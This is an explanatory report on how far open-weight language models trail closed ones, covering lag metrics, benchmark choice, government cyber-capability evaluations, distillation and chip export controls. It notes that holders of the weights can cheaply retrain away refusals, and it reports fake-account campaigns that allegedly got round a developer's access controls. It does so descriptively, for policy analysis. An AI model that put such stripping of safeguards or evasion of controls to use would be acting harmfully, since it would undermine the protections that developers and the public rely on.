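# Narrowing the gap between open and leading proprietary AI models within safety limits

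## Open and closed models, and the aim of keeping them close

Companies make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, available in two ways. Users can reach a *closed model* only through the servers of its developer or the developer's partners. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, modify and, with sufficient hardware, run. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. Many developers, researchers and governments want to narrow that gap because open models increase competition, reduce dependence on a few suppliers, and let researchers examine their inner workings. The difficulty is that nobody can take weights back once they are published.

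### What a developer publishes

A language model's weights are numbers. The model converts text into numbers and combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic to predict what comes next. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions, so the weights store what the model has learned. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, has 753 billion weights. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.51 terabytes, or about two bytes per weight. Anyone who copies that file gets the result of the whole training run without paying for it.

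Amazon offers both kinds of access to Ergo, its model for programming and office tasks. Customers can use Ergo on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, or download the weights from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). A Bedrock customer sends text to Amazon's machines, and Amazon can close the account. A customer who downloads the weights can run Ergo in a private data centre and retrain it on private data without Amazon's involvement. Few people own hardware that can run a model this large, so much of the use of open-weight models goes through hosting firms, but these firms compete with one another and none of them controls the model.

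Downloading a model also changes which safeguards apply. A *safeguard* is anything that stops a model from helping with harm. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others run on the server, including filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse, and account bans. Only the trained refusals come with a download. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, acknowledged this about its own releases in a December 2026 risk policy, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai.

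Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to drop these refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote in *Beyond the Binary*, a study from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, that such retraining requires minimal cost and effort. They added that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the damage. If a dangerous ability is discovered after release, the developer of a closed model can patch or withdraw the model, but a developer that has published weights can only post a corrected version and cannot recall copies of the old one.

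People often call these models "open source", which overstates how much has been released. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the Stanford computer scientist James Landay says, "'Open weight' is not the same as 'open source.'" Open-source software comes with the code others need to rebuild and improve it. The equivalent for a language model would include the training code and an account of the training data, and without these outsiders cannot reproduce the model from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, asks for. Fuller releases do exist, and Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code together.

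Licences differ as well. One of the ten points in the definition that Mozilla reproduces forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour. Meta's licence for its open-weight models broke that rule by prohibiting military use, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway, as Özcan and colleagues note. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. A lack of training data seriously hampers scientists who want to know why a model behaves as it does. For safety, though, the weights matter far more than the licence or the data recipe, because someone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals without the data.

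### The aim, and two positions it competes with

The *frontier* is the highest capability of any publicly available model at a given date. This excludes finished models that laboratories have not yet released, which they hold back for months. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The *capability gap* is the difference in measured ability between the best open-weight model and the best closed one. A *safety limit* is the level of risk above which a developer or government judges that nobody should publish a model's weights.

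In these terms, the aim is to make the capability gap as small as possible while keeping the risk of each release below the safety limit. The limit is a constraint, so a model's usefulness cannot justify exceeding it, whereas in a trade-off it could. Below the limit, there is no reason to hold a model back merely because it is good. A developer whose model fails the test can remove the dangerous ability, find a safeguard that survives retraining, or wait until defences outside the model improve. The permitted gap can therefore differ by subject, and might be zero for translation but wide for virology.

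Özcan and colleagues come close to this position. They want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks "can be effectively mitigated". They reject ideology, precedent and commercial pressure as grounds for release, along with the idea that openness is a goal in itself.

Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), is closer to the view that developers should release everything. In an internal memo reported in The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, he wrote that frontier AI should remain broadly accessible and that safety comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers. The argument, familiar from software security, is that many independent people find a system's flaws faster than a small closed team, and that restricting capable models mainly keeps them from defenders,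 since attackers will get them anyway.

Both parts of this argument are weaker for frontier models. When outsiders find a flaw in ordinary software, its maker can release a fix that most users install, but someone who prefers the flawed version of an open model can keep it forever. The claim that attackers will get the capability anyway is weakest when the developer would be the first to publish it. Tang's company also depends on open releases, which have spread its models around the world. That interest does not refute his argument, and the makers of closed models have an equally clear interest in the opposite conclusion.

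DeepSeek has moved from general openness towards openness within limits. It previously described itself as "adhering to an open-source approach", without naming exceptions. In its December 2026 policy, the company reaffirmed the open-weight path and said it does not regard openness as a risk in itself, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). It also set out, for the first time, conditions under which it would withhold weights. The policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, so its standing is unclear.

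The opposite view to Tang's is that open models should stay well behind the frontier. Its supporters argue that new dangers will then appear first in closed models, whose developers can still monitor users and cut them off, and that everyone else will have time to prepare. Some researchers have proposed enforcing such a gap and call it "precautionary friction". The phrase appears in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers that argues against their position. The essayist saw companies starting to act on the same view. OpenAI approved its open-weight model gpt-oss partly because it was behind the closed frontier, and Meta cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to keep its most capable future models to itself.

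The buffer view and the constrained aim can both lead to delaying the same model, but for different reasons. Under the constrained aim, a gap is undesirable, and a developer accepts it only when a particular model fails a particular test. Supporters of a buffer distrust the tests, so they would keep some gap even for a model that passed. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a developer judges a release safe because stronger closed models already exist, its safety limit depends on there being a gap.

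The essay proposes that developers be allowed to publish powerful models by default, and that governments restrict them only when the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would contain it. The author explicitly rejects an "absolutist commitment to open-sourcing everything". The essay and *Beyond the Binary* therefore both accept a limit, but they differ on the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues require evidence of safety before release, whereas the essayist requires confident evidence of danger before restriction, and fears that otherwise businesses and public agencies will have to rent indispensable tools from a handful of firms.

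Much then depends on how good the evidence is. In August 2025 the essayist wrote that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", a premise that now looks weaker. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, record that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. They also report growing evidence of AI in real cyberattacks. Failing to rule out a danger does not establish it, so such a test result would probably not justify a restriction under the essayist's rule, though it would be enough to stop a release under the rule of Özcan and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

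### From Llama 2 to Ergo

Meta published Llama 2 in mid-2023. Cloutier and colleagues count it as the first open model to approach the frontier, though their own figures show a wide gap. On an average of four tests, scaled so that the best result of the period on each test equals 100, Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024 with a score of 86. That December, DeepSeek's V3 came within two points of GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. But in September 2024 OpenAI had already released o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, and the older tests were too easy to measure what such a model could do.

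DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that the release caused the chipmaker Nvidia to suffer the largest one-day loss in value of any company in US stock market history. R1's importance was more symbolic than practical. Cloutier and colleagues maintain that nobody did economically valuable work with it. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed later that year, and the company delayed the largest model of the series. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language model in five years, two days before GPT-5, which was stronger and closed.

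By then the lead among open models was passing to Chinese developers. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many providers, were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. In July the Beijing company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which entered a public ranking of code for websites and user interfaces in first place. On professional tasks graded by experts, K3 trailed Anthropic's closed Fable 5 by 92 points on the Elo scale, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. A gap of that size means losing about 63% of comparisons.

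Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model and the first open-weight model the company developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The release put an American company alongside the Chinese laboratories near the top of the open field.

How far open models now are from the frontier depends heavily on the test, so anyone who claims the gap is closing must first establish how big it is. Amazon (2026) published Ergo's scores beside those of its rivals. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of the tasks at the first attempt and Ergo 74.2%, while the best closed model in the comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, solved 75.2%. Amazon also ran a private test of programming tasks from its own businesses, which it had kept out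 of Ergo's training data. Ergo scored 65.4% on this test and Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6%, while Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%. Ergo's twenty-point deficit is more believable because Amazon had reason to prefer the flattering result. Developers can train towards public tests, so near-parity on one of them may be weak evidence of how models compare on private work.

Narrowing the gap between open and proprietary models takes money and computing power. It also adds risk, because strong abilities arrive sooner in open models, which nobody can monitor or withdraw, and defenders have less time to prepare.

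Developers mostly set their own safety limits. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, but that most such efforts remain voluntary and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn them into law. One developer's limit does not bind the others. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can release, with hardly any testing, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

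## How the gap is measured

Researchers express the distance between open and closed models in points or in time. For points, they take the best closed model and the best open one on a given day and subtract one score from the other. The *lag* converts the distance into time. If a developer publishes a model's weights on date *D*, and the model scores *s* on some test, then

lag = *D* − *T*

where *T* is the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored at least *s*. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to each open model that had beaten every open model before it. By June 2026 only 23 of 324 had done so.

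The gap can look small in points but large in months, or the reverse. DeepSeek's V3 nearly tied with GPT-4o on older tests in December 2024, but GPT-4o was already seven months old and OpenAI had since released stronger models. Using a different, harder set of tests, yaroslavvb matched V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and put its lag at 9.8 months, the longest in the series. A small score difference can mean a long lag if closed models were slow to improve by that much, and a large one may mean a lag of only a few weeks if they improved quickly.

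### A worked example

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap using the Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The index comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi's lag at release was 64 days.

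By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, so *T* stayed at 1 September while the measurement date moved 29 days later. The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points above Kimi's 337. The lag would still have been 93 days if Fable 5.2 had scored 500, because the formula depends only on when closed models passed 337.

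The lag of the open field as a whole therefore grows by one day each day and drops when somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no stronger open model had appeared in the meantime, the lag would have grown to more than 190 days by 3 November, when K3.1 Pro would have cut it to 64. Amazon's Ergo did not reduce the lag in December because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of it. Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Ergo's release. Ergo was the leading American open model, and by this measure American open models were about three months behind Chinese ones.

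A lag quoted on release day is therefore the shortest of the release cycle. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and an average over all the days between releases would be higher. The lag also depends on the choice of *D*. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own servers in October, and for those weeks it was in effect a closed model. Counting from October would shorten the lag.

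### Merging many tests into one score

No single test can measure the gap for long, because strong models eventually answer nearly everything on an old test and weak models score close to zero on a new one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The index uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. An exam result depends on the student's ability and on the difficulty of the questions, and with enough students and questions a statistician can estimate both at once. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, uses the simplest version for its own comparisons. CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and takes the probability of success to be

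*p* = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

The ECI works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks and gives each one a slope as well as a difficulty. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that a benchmark's difficulty is the ability a model needs to score 50% on it, and its slope is how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each test should count.

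Points are meaningful only within a single index. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the ECI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That eight-point difference corresponds to as many as 31 points on the Artificial Analysis scale.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), with an average score difference of seven points. The gap varied a good deal and sometimes closed entirely. Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average score difference of eight points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and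 GPT-5.5.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened. The newer figure lies within the older estimate's interval, and Epoch changed its method, averaging over score levels in 2025 and over days in 2026.

The rule for ties matters more. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index for each sample. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favors open models. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag for 2026 rose from four months to six. A rough check also suggests a longer lag. Epoch calculates that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an eight-point rise takes about seven months.

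All these figures measure how long ago closed models were at the level open models have reached now. Many people instead want to know how long open models will take to reach today's frontier, which requires a forecast and can be much longer. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI when Moonshot announced it in July 2026. By extending the trend of Chinese models, the same analysis projected that they would not match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, until March 2027. That is eleven months after the announcement, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months. The projection assumes that past rates will continue, and one unusually good release could overturn it.

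### Different tests, different lags

Kimi K3's measured lag depends heavily on the index used. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, scaling01 found it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, about a third of its lag on the ECI. Tests of short coding problems and of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) make up 58% of that index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. It was much weaker in mathematics, where it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. Moonshot's announcement listed 35 benchmarks, of which 24 covered vision and agents and none seriously tested pure mathematics.

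This kind of selection isn't necessarily dishonest, since companies naturally report what their models do well, but it can change the measured gap by half a year. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, the results in its technical report put the model level with closed models about two months old. CAISI tested V4 Pro on a suite it had fixed in advance and found that the model performed similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

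The two suites' results differed most on tests whose questions developers could not have seen. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the scores were 97% and 100%. CAISI puts its overall results on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, and GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro. At that gap, V4 Pro would have about a 7% chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

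A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found the same split more widely. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. About 110 such crossings gave a current lag of 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones.

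Part of that difference may come from the testing. People who run private benchmarks often use other hosting firms to avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's servers, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. A few of the private tests were also not fully private. For instance, OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, which may have raised closed models' scores. Faulty hosting cannot explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own machines and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

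The size of the gap also depends on the subject tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) placed GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from December 2025 overall, but with one from February 2026 in cyber capability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber capability. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the best open model on a separate Epoch cyber index, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

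Analyses disagree even more about the trend. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Using the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the lag shrank from nearly ten months to between two and three and a half months over roughly the same period. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests, and conclude that open models match the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the previous one.

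That conclusion rests on three data points and on the choice of a starting model. The reasoning era began with o1-preview, which an open model matched after 8.5 months. For the current era, Cloutier and colleagues start from Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 overtook after 4.8 months. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests, and open models needed six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the gap shrank by much less than half. Cloutier and colleagues also use mostly public benchmarks, on which open models do best.

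### The AISI cyber study

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. It runs its own set of tasks on both open and closed models, which avoids many of the problems above. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of the two groups, appeared in July 2026. It covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the candidates for strongest open model on cyber tasks when they were released.

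The first part consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), attacking websites or breaking cryptography. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need:

- 18 for people with a technical background but little security knowledge
- 25 for apprentices with one to three years in the field
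- 19 for practitioners with three to ten years
- 8 for experts with more than ten years

AISI has 96 such tasks and used these 70 so it could compare the results with earlier ones. Each model had five attempts per task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, per attempt.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. These matches stayed the same when the models were given twenty times as many tokens and the full set of 96 tasks.

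The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

The open models did worse here. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far overall as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because AISI has few simulated networks and many narrow tasks. The stall is also hard to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill for step 12 or lost track of a long plan.

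Taking the two parts together, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months. In its earlier, unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. Because the tasks were largely the same, the drop is better evidence of narrowing than most, though only for cyber capability.

The open models were also far cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens and did not compare them at equal cost. One Opus run cost as much as about seventy V4-Pro runs, so an equal-cost comparison might show a smaller gap. The real prices may differ because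 AISI ran the open models through other hosts.

AISI also notes that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not establish that a model could break into a well-protected company. It adds that the results do not cover other subjects, and that it could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

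The first test of that came within weeks, when the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven. In a separate test of producing working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, and the best closed models did so in about 20.

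By December an open model had made up much of that ground. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier of June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights in November, about five months after that June benchmark. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July, while the capability available to anyone with a copy of the weights had risen considerably.

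For the two models in AISI's July study, the published estimates compare as follows.

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro, lag in months | GLM-5.2, lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI's full suites (CAISI; CAISI) | 8 | 6 |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 | 4 |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | more than 7 | just under 7 |

### What distorts the estimates

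The low figures in the first row are probably due partly to training aimed at public tests. Developers can do this without cheating, by training on practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark. Closed developers can do the same, but Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open developers do it more aggressively, since their models tend to do worse on private tests. It warns that its index may understate the gap for this reason. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Cloutier and colleagues rank Kimi K3 above Fable 5 in their tests but prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software around it.

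Weak elicitation makes the gap look larger than it is. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model through suitable prompts, tools and settings. Evaluators who treat every model alike may not find what suits a particular one. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. The underestimate can also grow after the test, because anyone can keep improving a model with open weights.

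CAISI's capability tests also ran the closed models with their server-side safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure what those models can do, but ordinary customers get a version that blocks some of the same tasks. The difference between what the public can get from closed and open models may therefore be smaller than the measured gap, especially in cyber security.

The lag formula can understate the gap because it counts from the date a closed model becomes available, and the developer may have had the model for months by then. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos Preview finished training in mid-February and count 114 days from then to the release of Fable 5, the first model of that generation available to the general public.

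Open developers also delay releasing finished models, so only the difference between the two delays affects the measured gap. If a closed developer waits *a* days before release and an open developer waits *b* days, the lag between the finished models is the published lag plus *a* − *b*. Nobody outside the companies knows both numbers. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in American laboratories adds about a month. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new, since OpenAI held GPT-4 back even longer, and so cannot explain the faster catch-up they observe. That is a fair reply about the trend, but the published lag still understates the size of the gap.

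Some models are missing from the indices. Epoch AI scores only models with enough public results, which excluded Mythos Preview and may exclude other closed models that companies keep for themselves or a few partners. Leaving out open models can also make the gap look wider. In October 2025, Epoch had too few results to score gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, and cautioned that the current gap was probably narrower than it looked.

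## What makes the gap widen or narrow

The capability gap narrows whenever open models improve faster than closed ones. Some causes affect only one group, such as a government restricting one country's supply of chips. Others, such as cheaper computing, help both groups, and the gap then depends on which group can make better use of them.

### Falling training costs

Training a model to a fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe training as two conversions. Chips turn an investment of *i* dollars into a number of operations, *h*(*i*), and algorithms turn those operations into performance:

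*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*))

Better chips and algorithms let developers get more performance from the same investment. This has an *access effect*, where followers need less money to reach a level that leaders passed earlier, and a *performance effect*, where leaders can use their larger budgets to reach a level nobody has reached before.

Machine-learning chips have doubled their operations per dollar about every two years, and in image recognition the operations needed for a given accuracy have halved every nine months. Together these trends would cut the cost of a given level of performance about thirteenfold in two years. Suppose we round this to tenfold, and each tenfold increase in effective computing adds 20 points to a model's score.

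| | Follower spends $100 million | Leader spends $1 billion | Leader raises spending to $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 100 points | 120 points | – |
| Year 2 | 120 points | 140 points | 160 points |

The follower reaches 120 points two years after the leader, which by then is at 140. Cheaper training has given the follower an ability it could not afford before, but the gap is still 20 points and the lag is still two years. If the leader also spends ten times as much, the gap doubles to 40 points.

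Falling costs alone close the gap only on tasks where extra performance stops being useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by spending more on that task. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. Developers who are behind can catch up completely on such tasks while still trailing on hard ones.

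Leading developers have raised their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4. In April 2024, Withers warned the US government in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that growing costs and secrecy might make open models lag further behind. Open models have nevertheless stayed a few months behind on most public measures.

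Cheaper training alone does not seem to explain this. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that DeepSeek's updated R1, released three months later with the same score, took 4.0 × 10²⁴, about an eighth as many. Cheaper chips do not reduce the number of operations, and better algorithms alone, at the rate above, would take about 27 months to reduce it that much. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 with perhaps an eleventh of the training computation. However, Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and algorithms may improve faster for language than for images. Training aimed at public tests could also account for some of the reduction.

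Another likely reason is that copying is easier than inventing. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory makes an advance, others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next advance. A follower can wait to see which ideas work and put its limited computing power into those. Secrecy slows followers down, but employees change companies and separate teams often find the same method.

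### Distillation

Followers can also learn directly from a leader's model. In *distillation*, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. The student learns to predict the teacher's text just as it would predict text written by people. The answers can include worked solutions and successful sequences of actions with software tools, which are expensive to get from human experts.

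Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude, and in February 2026 it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of getting round its controls. It counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million prompts, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

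Those 29 million exchanges average about 1,160 per account. An automated coding tool can generate that many in ordinary use, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot one account at a time. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that on 10 September Anthropic also accused Chinese laboratories of passing their own users' data to Claude in order to distil the model. Real users' questions would make good training prompts because they resemble the work a model will later have to do.

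China's commerce ministry said American officials' accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that distillation is a common way to compress models and that Anthropic wanted to protect a monopoly. His first point is true but does not address the charge about fake accounts. On his second, Anthropic does have a commercial interest in making the accusation, but its Chinese rivals also have one in denying it.

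Even if Anthropic's counts are accurate, they do not show how much the student models learned. At a generous 2,000 tokens each, 29 million exchanges would be 58 billion tokens. Alibaba trained its older Qwen2.5-72B model on 18 trillion, about 300 times as many. Distilled answers on that scale cannot be the main source of a model's general knowledge. They could still matter a great deal late in training, when developers use much smaller amounts of carefully chosen text to teach reasoning and tool use. Testing this directly would require training the same model with and without the teacher's answers, which only the accused companies can do.

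Closed developers can make distillation harder by looking for groups of accounts that send similar prompts, checking customers' identities, and showing only a summary of a model's reasoning. These measures also inconvenience honest customers, and researchers who want to study the full reasoning lose access to it.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) provides the best evidence that such defences affect the gap. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026. An unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed its delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is one anonymous account of one model, and other factors may explain much of the delay. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model of 750 billion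 parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size, so losing the ability to distil from another model may slow a capable laboratory without stopping it.

Distillation can shorten the lag, but it cannot begin until the teacher model is available. To overtake the leading proprietary models, an open developer also needs other sources of improvement.

### Chip controls

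The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in the development of Kimi K3. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop companies from getting round the restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

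*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. Since 19 November, anyone supplying advanced chips has needed a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The same applies when someone who already has the chips changes how they use them. Data centres already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users.

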